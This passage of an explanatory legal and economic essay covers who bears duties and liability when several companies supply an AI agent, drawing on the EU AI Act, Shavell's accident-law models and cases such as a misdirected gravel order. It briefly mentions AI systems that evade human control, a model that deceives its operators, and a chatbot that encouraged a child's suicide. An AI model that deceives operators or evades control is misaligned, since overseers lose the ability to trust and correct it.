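# Assigning duties in advance and liability after harm when several parties supply an AI agent

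## The parties behind an AI agent and two ways to hold them responsible

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps, usually by calling other programs. It can search the web, change a database, send a message or place an order. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe a duty or pay for damage. Anyone who wants compensation must seek it from a person or company behind the agent, and there are usually several. One company trains the model, others supply the tools, another combines these parts into a product, a business deploys it, and a user gives it instructions.

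Law and contract can give each of these parties duties before anything goes wrong, or settle who must pay after an accident. The European Union has a large statute of each kind. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that the AI Act assigns obligations to participants along the supply chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault. The party with the duties is often not the one that pays, and sometimes nobody pays. This is easy to miss because "responsible" can mean either having a duty or having to pay.

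### From an instruction to a broken wall

Suppose a small landscaping firm subscribes to an ordering agent made for the building trades, and the firm's office assistant tells the agent to have two tonnes of gravel delivered to the Mill Lane job by Thursday. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) splits tasks like this into a sequence of exchanges between separately owned pieces of software, and the gravel order follows that sequence closely.

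The assistant is the end user and the landscaping firm is the deployer. The instruction goes first to the agent software, which was built by a system provider. The software adds its information about the firm's jobs and accounts and a list of the tools it can call, then sends everything as text to a language model on the servers of another company, the model developer. The model keeps no memory of earlier exchanges and cannot act by itself. It returns only text, in this case a request to look up the address.

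The agent software applies its own rules to that reply and calls a tool provider's address service. The service returns two sites, one in Mill Lane and one in Mill Lane North, and the agent software sends both back to the model. In its next reply, the model selects the wrong site and requests an order. The agent software passes the order to a builders' merchant, a second tool provider, through the merchant's API (application programming interface, a way for one program to use another). The merchant's system checks that the firm's account permits the purchase and accepts the order. On Thursday a lorry tips two tonnes of gravel against a stranger's garden wall, which collapses.

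The owner of the wall is a third party: she has no contract with anybody who supplied or used the agent. Victims like her are common. Public databases hold records of more than 9,000 AI incidents since 2016, and Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite earlier research on such records which found that the people harmed are often outsiders, groups or society at large, and not the system's users. (The records cover AI of every kind, agents included.)

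Burgess argues that every party in the chain is free to refuse what reaches it. The model's operator need not answer a prompt, and the agent's builder need not let the software act on the answer. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the parties later in the chain. The agent's owner must fix any problems involving outsiders, and the end user carries the final responsibility for having used the chain at all. This account is good at identifying who could have refused but poor at identifying who could have known there was a reason to, since the office assistant may never have seen that there were two addresses.

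Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make the general objection that a rule holding one party responsible for everything makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Users, for example, understand their own purposes best but may know nothing of failure modes that a developer found long before. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes treating an agent as a stack of layers and holding whoever controls a layer liable when it fails. Applying that rule requires first working out who controls each layer.

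### Who controls what

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community between March and May 2026. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), names seven categories of actor. A working document in its annex lists nine, because it separates out the companies that make and run the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the steps of a complex workflow.

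| Party | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model design, training data, safety tests, guardrails, stated limits on use | How others use the model, prompt it or train it further |
| Tool provider | The tool's code, security, access controls and rate limits | When an agent will call the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider (hosts the place where others build agents) | Terms of use, choice of models and applications on offer, platform security | The form and use of the finished agent |
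| Orchestration provider | Routing logic, default guardrails, capacity | The customer's sequence of steps, and the tools and data the customer connects |
| Orchestration operator | Daily configuration, approvals, monitoring, pausing and rolling back | The behaviour of the underlying model |
| System provider | The agent's design: standing instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, features for human approval | How the deployer uses the agent and relies on it, and the quality of the deployer's data |
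| Deployer | Permissions, access to data, extra guardrails, procedures for human oversight | Flaws in the system's design, failures of outside tools |
| End user | Instructions, reliance on results, monitoring, approval at set points | Flaws in the system's design, failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Very little: may challenge a decision or seek a remedy | Every decision in the supply chain |

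IMDA offers the categories as archetypes and the annex as a starting guide, and does not claim that the group agreed on the annex. The group included staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google but no consumer organisation. This is a reason for some caution about its views on who should pay, but less so about an inventory of controls.

Many of the parties in the table could be held responsible for the mistake in the gravel order. The address service returned a near-duplicate address, and the model picked the wrong one. The system provider did not build a step to confirm ambiguous addresses, the landscaping firm let the agent buy without approval, and the assistant could have typed a postcode.

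The companies that know enough to prevent an accident tend not to be the ones with the power to prevent it. According to IMDA, model developers have the most control over a system's baseline behaviour but know little about the setting where it will be used. Each party further down the supply chain knows more about the particular use and its risks but has less control over how the model behaves. Agents widen this gap because they combine the model with memory, tools and access to outside systems, and the model developer never tested that combination.

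Passing the information along would help, but Reed and colleagues identify three obstacles. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Some do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks come from the interaction of several suppliers' parts, so they appear only once the agent is running. The gravel order may be an example of this third obstacle, since both search results were correct, the choice between them was plausible, and no component would have seemed broken when tested alone.

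*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts that model companies cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only inside a particular agent, but points out that some protections work better in the model than downstream. For example, if the model had no safeguard against reproducing sensitive training data, every company that builds on it would have to build its own overlapping one. IMDA's members disagreed about how much model developers should do. Some would expect them to deal only with general risks such as false output or data leakage, while others held that the party with most control over the model should take robust measures at the source and share more information with everyone else.

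The mismatch also varies in degree. A developer can cut off a customer if it serves its model through an API, but not if it has released the model for download. A deployer that cannot alter a model can still withhold the company's payment details from it. IMDA thinks control may shift towards the developer for agents built on the most advanced models.

The rows also don't correspond one-to-one with companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) distinguishes an "actor", which is an organisation, from the "role" it performs, and lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. A deployer that builds its agent in-house is also a system provider. If the builders' merchant had offered customers its own ordering agent, it would have been both system provider and tool provider. A role can also be split between firms. One firm may write an API while another wraps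 it in a Model Context Protocol server, a standard connector between agents and tools. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents whose plugins, memory and sub-agents come from different contributors.

The names for these parties also vary. In the AI Act, a "deployer" is the organisation that uses a system under its own authority, whereas Reed and colleagues use the term for the company that adapts the model for a purpose. It is safer to ask what a company did with the particular system, whatever it calls itself.

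### Two senses of "responsible"

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He used a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with "a distinctive place or office in a social organization". After the ship sank with everyone aboard, a court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. This is liability-responsibility, which means having to accept punishment or blame, or pay compensation, for what happened.

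Hart identified two further senses of responsibility. Capacity-responsibility concerns whether a person has the mental powers to answer for their conduct. Causal responsibility means having caused an outcome, and it can apply to things as well as people, as when the captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. An AI agent can be responsible for a broken wall only in this causal sense.

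Prospective role assignment applies the first of Hart's senses of responsibility to a supply chain. Before any harm occurs, a statute, technical standard or contract gives each party duties according to its role. Retrospective liability applies the second sense and determines, after harm, who must compensate whom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* explains how the two are usually connected: people hold the captain liable for the wreck because the ship's safety was his duty.

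Fault and the obligation to pay compensation do not always go together. Someone who hires a car may owe part of the repair bill after an accident that was not their fault, because the contract puts that risk on the hirer. Most people would say that a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase owes the owner something, but they would not blame him. Requiring someone to pay and blaming them can therefore need separate justifications. A company may also neglect a duty for years and owe no compensation because it harmed nobody.

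A rule written before any harm occurs can still belong with retrospective liability. The contract for the hired car, for example, comes before the accident, but its clause on repairs applies only once there is damage to pay for.

Both approaches face what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), with examples including oil spills and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that blaming only individuals punishes some who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation either treats its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He also rejected the excuse that someone else would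 have done the same, because everyone involved could use it, leaving no one responsible.

Part of Thompson's answer is to describe the harm more narrowly. "The damage from the oil spill" has no identifiable author, but "the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well" may well have one. Similarly, half a dozen parties contributed to the broken wall, but only one wrote agent software that places an order without asking when the address is ambiguous. Thompson doubted that this approach would ever account for all the harm, because he thought the individual faults behind a large disaster add up to less than the damage.

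For the remainder he proposed "prospective design responsibility", which means appointing particular people in advance, independent and well informed, to monitor how the organisation works and get its defects corrected. If they neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame for the next failure. He acknowledged the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people.

The remedy only partly applies to AI agents. Thompson was writing about complex organisations, where a victim who cannot find the guilty official can still sue the organisation. The gravel order involved separate companies and, as Reed and colleagues note, none of them controls the whole chain. Peter Cane, writing in 2016 about public offices, argued that role-responsibility rests on authority and power. A captain can give orders to the whole ship, but a model developer cannot order a landscaping firm to check its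 addresses unless a contract or statute gives it that power.

### The terms of a claim

Under the rule of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or bear its obligations, so the owner of the wall can't rely on whatever the system provider promised the landscaping firm. To get compensation, she has to turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and most likely to negligence.

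There she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in her position. She must also show fault, which in negligence means conduct below the standard the law required, and that this conduct caused her loss. Under strict liability she would not have to prove fault, but she would still have to show damage, its cause and, if the claim concerns a product, a defect.

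Several companies may be liable to her for the damage to the wall. Under joint and several liability, each of them owes her the whole sum, so she can collect from whichever is easiest to reach. The one that pays can then claim contribution, meaning shares of the bill, from the others. The cost may also shift under an indemnity, which is a promise by one contracting party to cover specified losses or claims of another. The landscaping firm may have given one to the system provider when it accepted the terms of service. An indemnity doesn't change her rights, but it may mean that a company she never sued bears the cost.

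Statutory roles, contract terms, negligence, product liability and the rules for dividing a loss each address part of this problem, and four questions help compare them. Is it triggered by a role, a contract, a careless act or a defect? Whom does it bind, and does that include the company that could have prevented the harm? Who can enforce it? This matters because a duty owed only to a regulator or a customer does not compensate the wall's owner. And when does it fail, leaving her to pay for the wall herself?

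## How advance duties and later liability change each party's incentives

A rule about who pays for the damaged wall in Mill Lane may prevent similar damage in future, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on avoiding them. Economists have studied accident law in these terms since the 1970s, and their basic model can be used to compare advance duties with later liability.

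### The cost of care and the cost of accidents

The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with a party whose activity may injure a stranger. Let *x* be what the party spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would do. More care lowers the probability, though each extra euro achieves less than the one before. The best level of care for society is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

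*x + p(x)h*

That level rarely eliminates accidents, since beyond some point care costs more than the harm it prevents.

In an invented example, a property manager (the deployer) uses an AI agent to run the pumps and valves of an office block. Each year there is a 5% chance that a wrong command will flood the printing works next door and destroy €1,000,000 worth of machines and paper. For €12,000 a year, the manager can have a technician approve unusual commands, which cuts the chance to 3%. Without the technician, the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the harm) is €50,000 a year. With the technician, the expected loss is €30,000 and the total including the €12,000 fee is €42,000, so the technician is worth hiring.

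But the flood damages someone else's property, so a manager who never had to pay for it would save €12,000 by doing nothing. Strict liability makes the manager pay for every flood. Its costs then match society's, and it prefers getting the technician's approval, at an expected total of €42,000, to doing nothing, at €50,000. Negligence creates the same incentive if the courts treat that approval as reasonable care. The manager can then spend €12,000 and owe nothing, or save the money and face an expected bill of €50,000.

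Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out which precautions were worth taking and which ones the manager took. The court can easily check whether there was a technician, but not how carefully he read each request before approving it. Negligence therefore gives the manager little reason to care how well the technician reads the requests.

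Strict liability and negligence also leave the remaining losses with different parties. Even with the technician, the chance of a flood is 3% a year. A careful manager pays for that flood under strict liability but not under negligence, where the printing works bears an expected loss of €30,000 a year. Negligence can therefore encourage too much of a risky activity. Under that rule, the manager will use the agent whenever it is worth more than €12,000 a year to the business, although the full cost to society is €42,000.

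The legal scholar Gabriel Weil uses this distinction between care and activity to argue for strict liability on AI developers. In his view, negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for deciding to release a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He found that developers defended themselves by saying they had taken reasonable precautions, and he found no case in which one had called such behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. His reply is convincing for a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself, but less so for the pump agent, because few juries would think it careless to use such an agent with a technician checking its commands.

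The problem is simpler if either of two parties could prevent the accident alone. The law should then leave the precaution to the party that can take it at lower cost, the "least-cost avoider" in early work by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi (1970). In the gravel order, this was probably the system provider, which could write one confirmation step for all its customers, while every user would have to remember the postcode every time. Shavell points out that this approach depends on one party's precaution being enough by itself. But most precautions around an agent only make harm less likely, and several parties can each take some.

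### Four things that decide which approach works better

In the example so far, the manager could pay €1,000,000, the printing works knew whom to sue, and the lawsuit cost nothing. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. They are whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risk, whether the party that caused the harm can pay, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

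**Ability to pay.** A company cannot lose more than it has, so if the manager's assets are only €400,000, a flood costs it €400,000. Reducing the chance of a flood by two percentage points is then worth €8,000 to the manager, less than the technician's €12,000 fee. Under strict liability, the manager will hire the technician only if its assets exceed €600,000, because 2% of €600,000 is €12,000. Negligence with a clear standard works better. Hiring the technician frees the manager from liability for the whole 5% risk, so it will do so if its assets exceed €240,000.

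Ramakrishnan applies this point to the developers of the most powerful models, which might cause more damage than any company could pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, advanced measures cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance, and comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% chance. Under strict liability, the developer stays with the basic measures because the advanced ones cost $40 million more but reduce its own expected losses by only $25 million.

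Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to go beyond basic measures, because it may escape liability if it has been careful. His figures only partly support this. With basic measures, the developer spends $10 million and has a 1% chance of losing everything, for a total expected loss of $60 million. It would therefore spend $50 million to be free of liability, but not $200 million. The comprehensive measures would prevent a further $800 million of expected damage for an extra $150 million, but neither rule would make the developer adopt them.

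Liability can make a company in financial trouble more dangerous. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused a disaster and expects the compensation to bankrupt it. It has little more to lose, so it may take new risks to try to earn enough to survive.

An advance duty does not depend on the company's ability to pay later. An inspector can check that the manager has hired a technician whether the manager has €100,000 or €100 million. Shavell discusses other remedies, including minimum assets, compulsory insurance and a tax equal to the expected harm. A manager with €100,000 could never pay for the flood, but it could pay a tax of €50,000 a year that fell to €30,000 once it hired the technician. To set such a tax, someone would have to estimate the risk in advance.

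**Escaping a lawsuit.** Some companies could pay damages but never have to, because the victim does not know whom to sue or cannot prove the case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from defendants having too little money. Disappearing defendants are likely to be common with AI agents. The owner of the garden wall, for example, can see the lorry but not the address service or the model.

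If only half of victims can prove negligence, a manager will hire the technician only if the manager has more than €480,000 in assets, twice the earlier figure. The effect is worse under strict liability if only half of victims sue. The technician then saves the manager €10,000 in expected compensation but costs €12,000, so no manager will hire one, whatever its assets.

To make up for victims who don't sue, Shavell proposes raising the damages in cases that succeed. If half of victims sue, each of them should receive twice the harm, or €2,000,000 for the flood. But higher damages have no effect on a company that could not pay them. The manager would now hire the technician only if it had assets of more than €1.2 million.

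Administrative costs favour liability for rare harms, because courts and lawyers cost money only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation can be cheaper if breaches are easy to see, if random inspections are enough, or if millions of people suffer small losses that each would have to prove separately. A victim deciding whether to sue weighs only her own costs and likely compensation. If an agent's mistake destroys a wall that costs €3,000 to rebuild and a lawyer would charge €5,000, the owner will probably let the matter drop, and the companies behind the agent will have no reason to add a confirmation step.

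A company usually knows its own risks and costs better than an official does. This is an argument for strict liability, because a regulator, or a court in a negligence case, must estimate what a precaution would cost and how much good it would do. Sometimes a regulator knows more than the company, for instance about an invisible pollutant whose victims do not realise they have been breathing it.

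Neither the developer nor the deployer of an AI agent has all the relevant information, but knowledge of the most serious risks is more concentrated. Ramakrishnan thinks the leading developers hold so much of the expertise that society relies on them to discover the dangers of their own products.

Shavell concluded that societies had been broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. AI agents can cause harms that resemble either kind. The misdirected gravel is much like any other delivery accident, with one visible victim and a modest loss. A flaw in a model that runs inside thousands of agents is more like pollution, because the harm may be widespread, hard to trace and too large for the company responsible to pay for.

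### When several parties can take precautions

The pump agent also has a system provider. Suppose the law makes the provider and the manager strictly liable for floods and splits the cost equally between them. The technician now saves the manager only €10,000 a year, which is 2% of its €500,000 share. Even a manager with plenty of money will refuse to spend €12,000 on the technician. The other €10,000 of the benefit goes to the provider, which pays nothing for the technician.

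Shavell shows that this problem is general. When parties act independently under strict liability, each will take the right amount of care only if it expects to bear the whole loss. That is impossible if their payments have to add up to the loss.

The two companies could solve the problem by agreement. Together they save €20,000 by spending €12,000, so both would gain if the provider contributed €5,000 towards the technician. But they would need to know what the technician is worth and agree on terms. Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that such bargaining can be relied on. He cites experiments that do not support the theory behind it, and notes that the unpredictability of AI systems makes bargaining even harder.

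Negligence deals with the problem better, at least if courts apply it accurately. A party that takes reasonable care pays nothing, and a party that is the only careless one pays for all the harm. If the manager doesn't hire the technician for €12,000, it can expect to pay €50,000, or €25,000 if the provider is also careless and they share the cost. It therefore hires the technician in both cases.

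The right level of care for one party can depend on what the other has done. Suppose the provider could make the agent pause and run a safety check before any risky command. This costs €6,000 a year for each building and, like the technician, cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. Using both cuts it to 2.5%. The total annual cost of precautions and expected losses is €42,000 with only the technician, €36,000 with only the safety check, and €43,000 with both, so the safety check alone is the best choice. A court that looked at each precaution separately would call both reasonable, because each one, when the other is absent, reduces expected losses by €20,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

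Other precautions work only together. A technician cannot approve commands that the software never displays. If the provider can add an approval screen for €3,000, the screen and the technician together cost €15,000 and prevent €20,000 of expected losses. Yet if the companies split liability equally, the manager still will not pay €12,000 for the technician to save €10,000 in expected liability. The provider can foresee this, so it has no reason to build the screen.

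A law requiring every deployer to employ a technician would avoid this problem. The manager would have to hire one regardless of its assets or who else benefited. The provider would then have a reason to build the screen, which would cost it €3,000 and save it €10,000. But a uniform duty also requires technicians where they do little good. In a building that already has the safety check, the technician cuts the risk by only half a percentage point. That reduction is worth €5,000 a year, which is €7,000 less than the technician costs.

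### Why a modest duty and liability can work together

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on one. Regulation alone gives poor results because the regulator does not know how dangerous each party's activity is, as does liability alone because some parties will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. If only one is used, either may be the better choice.

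In the office-block example, suppose the regulator cannot tell which buildings need a technician but knows that a €3,000 leak alarm would cut the risk by half a percentage point in all of them. The alarm is worth €5,000 in every building, more than it costs, so requiring it everywhere is justified. Strict liability alone would not have led a manager with €200,000 in assets to buy one, because the alarm would have been worth only €1,000 to that manager. Liability can then encourage further precautions where they are worthwhile. A manager with enough money will hire a technician where that would cut the risk by another two percentage points, but not where the gain is small. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability, and it needs to know less.

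Clear duties can also make negligence liability work better. Shavell shows that companies may spend too much on care, to be safe, if they are unsure how a court will judge their precautions. A published standard gives them and the court a definite starting point.

This combination works only if a company that has met the standard can still be liable. If fitting the alarm ended the manager's liability, the manager would have little reason to hire a technician. However, when an activity benefits people who do not pay for it, the threat of lawsuits may discourage too much of it, which is an argument for limiting liability. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) explores when advance standards should reduce or replace tort liability for this reason.

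### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for risks

Shavell's comparison starts from what each party knows, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability also affects what companies want to know. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour creates records, so a developer that never runs the test leaves less evidence if the model later injures someone. The records may help the victim prove that the model was capable of causing the injury and that the developer knew of the danger. In the United States, such proof can lead to punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation and are meant to punish the defendant.

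Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and lawsuits add to that pressure. Ramakrishnan compares this effect with the history of toxic substances. He thinks the problem is especially serious for advanced AI because some of the worst possibilities, such as systems that evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood, and developers are best placed to study them.

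Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this. Punitive damages would still be available, and evidence that the model caused the harm would hurt the developer more, because the victim would no longer also have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between offering a model through an API and releasing it for anyone to download. With an API, the developer can keep logs that link a cyberattack to the model. After a public release, victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore favors public release, the riskier choice. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a court may find the public release careless, but strict liability removes that deterrent.

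Ramakrishnan bases this argument largely on reasoning about incentives and on experience in other industries. Early lawsuits against AI developers provide evidence both for and against it. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. Objections from OpenAI's own safety staff have thus become part of the case against it, as Ramakrishnan's argument would predict. But OpenAI's defence also relies on testing. The company says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and published the results, an argument that a developer with no tests could not have made.

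Negligence liability gives developers a reason to run the tests that a court would expect. It gives them much less reason to search for dangers that nobody outside the company has thought of, because a court is unlikely to blame them for not searching, and anything they found could be used against them.

Disclosure duties could change this calculation. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Ramakrishnan's own footnotes show that his claim is too strong when he writes that AI developers face no regulatory regime like those that push makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test their products and disclose the risks. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety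 incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws penalize companies that stay silent, but they answer only part of Ramakrishnan's objection. A duty to report incidents does not make a company look for hidden dangers, and may even give it a reason not to look. The safety frameworks help only if, and as far as, they commit the developer to serious testing. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the damages that might follow from an incriminating report. And because the laws are aimed at catastrophic harm, they would not help the printing works.

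Ramakrishnan considers several ways to strengthen liability. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not employing those experts. He doubts that these measures would be enough, because extra damages do not deter a company that expects to escape a lawsuit, or one that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. He concludes that the law must require the leading developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do.

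Herbosch is more optimistic about liability. He considers the incentives of the developer, the deployer and the victim. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car may not even know that AI was involved, so leaving the loss with the cyclist would do nothing to prevent further accidents. Herbosch would therefore give such victims a claim against both the developer and the deployer. He would generally make the developer strictly liable, with exceptions for harm that follows from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision and for agents that greatly benefit the rest of society.

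The better the deployer understood the agent, the more demanding its duty of care would be. A doctor who used a simple classification tool and had full information about its limits would face a standard close to strict liability. Someone relying on a self-driving car would face a lower standard, because nobody can anticipate everything that might go wrong with it. The developer would therefore have a reason to share information and make the agent's behaviour easier to explain, since a well-informed deployer takes on more of the responsibility.

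Herbosch expects liability to encourage disclosure, while Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage disclosure. Both can be right because they have different kinds of information in mind. A warning that an agent confuses similar street names is easy to give, and the landscaping firm can act on it by requiring postcodes. If the firm doesn't, it will bear more of the blame. A finding that a model occasionally deceives its operators would give the firm little to act on but could greatly help a victim's lawyer.

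Herbosch's approach could also encourage developers to issue too many warnings. A landscaping firm that received eighty pages of them would count as well informed without understanding the risks. He partly anticipates this by making the deployer's duty depend on its expertise, the agent's complexity and what the developer told it. He also warns against rewarding developers for pointing out deployers' carelessness when they could be reducing the harm.

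Herbosch sees a case for reducing the liability of developers and deployers when an agent benefits people who pay nothing for it, as a car that reduces accidents does. Making these companies pay for all the harm while others enjoy much of the benefit could discourage useful products. But reducing their liability would leave more of the loss with victims, so he suggests spreading part of it across society through insurance or public subsidies.

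He thinks none of this requires a new system of liability. Older technologies can also be complex and benefit outsiders, and courts have dealt with uncertain causes in medical cases. He would refine the existing rules, for example by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would extend strict liability to more AI errors.

This argument is strong for the pump agent, where the danger is familiar, the victim is next door and a reasonably wealthy company could pay for the damage. It is weaker for the developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion loss. Better liability rules would not enable that company to pay the remaining $195 billion, or make it want to look for a danger when it is safer for the company not to know.

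## The EU AI Act: duties that follow from a party's role

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates both general-purpose models and AI systems. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies build on them. AI systems are the finished products that contain a model. An agent usually involves both. When a company builds an agent on somebody else's model, the company and the model developer have different sets of duties (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*).

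A system supplier's duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. The Act's fullest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products (or such products themselves), or systems for use in one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and critical infrastructure. Ordering building materials is not one of these areas, so in the gravel case the Act did not require the system provider to test for ambiguous addresses or the landscaping firm to supervise the order. Only the model developer had substantial duties under the Act, and they concerned the model in general.

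But the same firm could easily come under the strictest rules. Suppose it advertises for a groundskeeper, receives 80 applications and subscribes to an AI recruitment agent. The agent reads the CVs, checks each applicant's certificates with an outside service, ranks the applicants and drafts the rejections. Software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates is on the high-risk list.

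### What each party must do and pass on

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. The first describes how the company trained and tested the model. It is available on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and it must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own obligations. An annex lists the fairly basic minimum content of this second set: the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, how the model connects to other software, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and some information about the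 training data.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Systemic risk means, roughly, that a very capable model could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, companies that follow the Code must examine how a model behaves as an agent, when it can use tools and pursue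 a goal over many steps. They must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An agent that unfairly rejects a groundskeeper does not fall under any of these.

The provider of the recruitment agent has the longest list of duties. Article 16 requires it to make sure the agent meets the Act's standards on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Before selling the agent, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this check itself. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database. If the provider later finds that the agent does not comply, it must correct or withdraw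 it.

The provider must give the landscaping firm instructions for use. They must cover the agent's purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

The firm is the deployer, and its duties in Article 26 build on those instructions. It must follow them and assign supervision of the agent to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also sets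 out that an employer must tell its staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. The firm must tell the 80 applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

Information therefore moves in both directions. The model developer informs the system provider, the provider informs the deployer, and the deployer reports back on problems that arise in use. But how well each party does its part depends on the information it receives. If the instructions omit the fact that the agent gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, the firm can follow them fully and still reject good applicants because of those gaps.

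The record-keeping duties matter especially for agents, because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

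The provider and the deployer must each keep only the logs under their own control. The provider of the recruitment agent probably holds the record of which tools the agent called, while the landscaping firm holds the emails and the supervisor's approvals. The model developer and the certificate service also have records, but these articles do not require them to keep any, because neither is the provider or deployer of the high-risk system. The Act also leaves the contents of a log largely open, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A company could therefore record that the agent ranked an applicant 74th without recording why.

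People who use an agent privately have none of these duties. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in the course of a personal, non-professional activity, so a homeowner who has an agent choose a gardener is not a deployer. The firm's office assistant is not a deployer either, because she types the instructions under the firm's authority.

### How someone else can become the provider

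If the provider's duties always stayed with the original company, whatever others later did to its product, they would be easy to escape. Article 25 therefore moves them to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of three things.

A party becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its own name or trademark on the system. For example, a trade association that sold the recruitment agent to its members as its own product would become the provider, although its contract with the original company may allocate the duties differently.

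It can make a substantial modification to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. (The Product Liability Directive has its own definition.)

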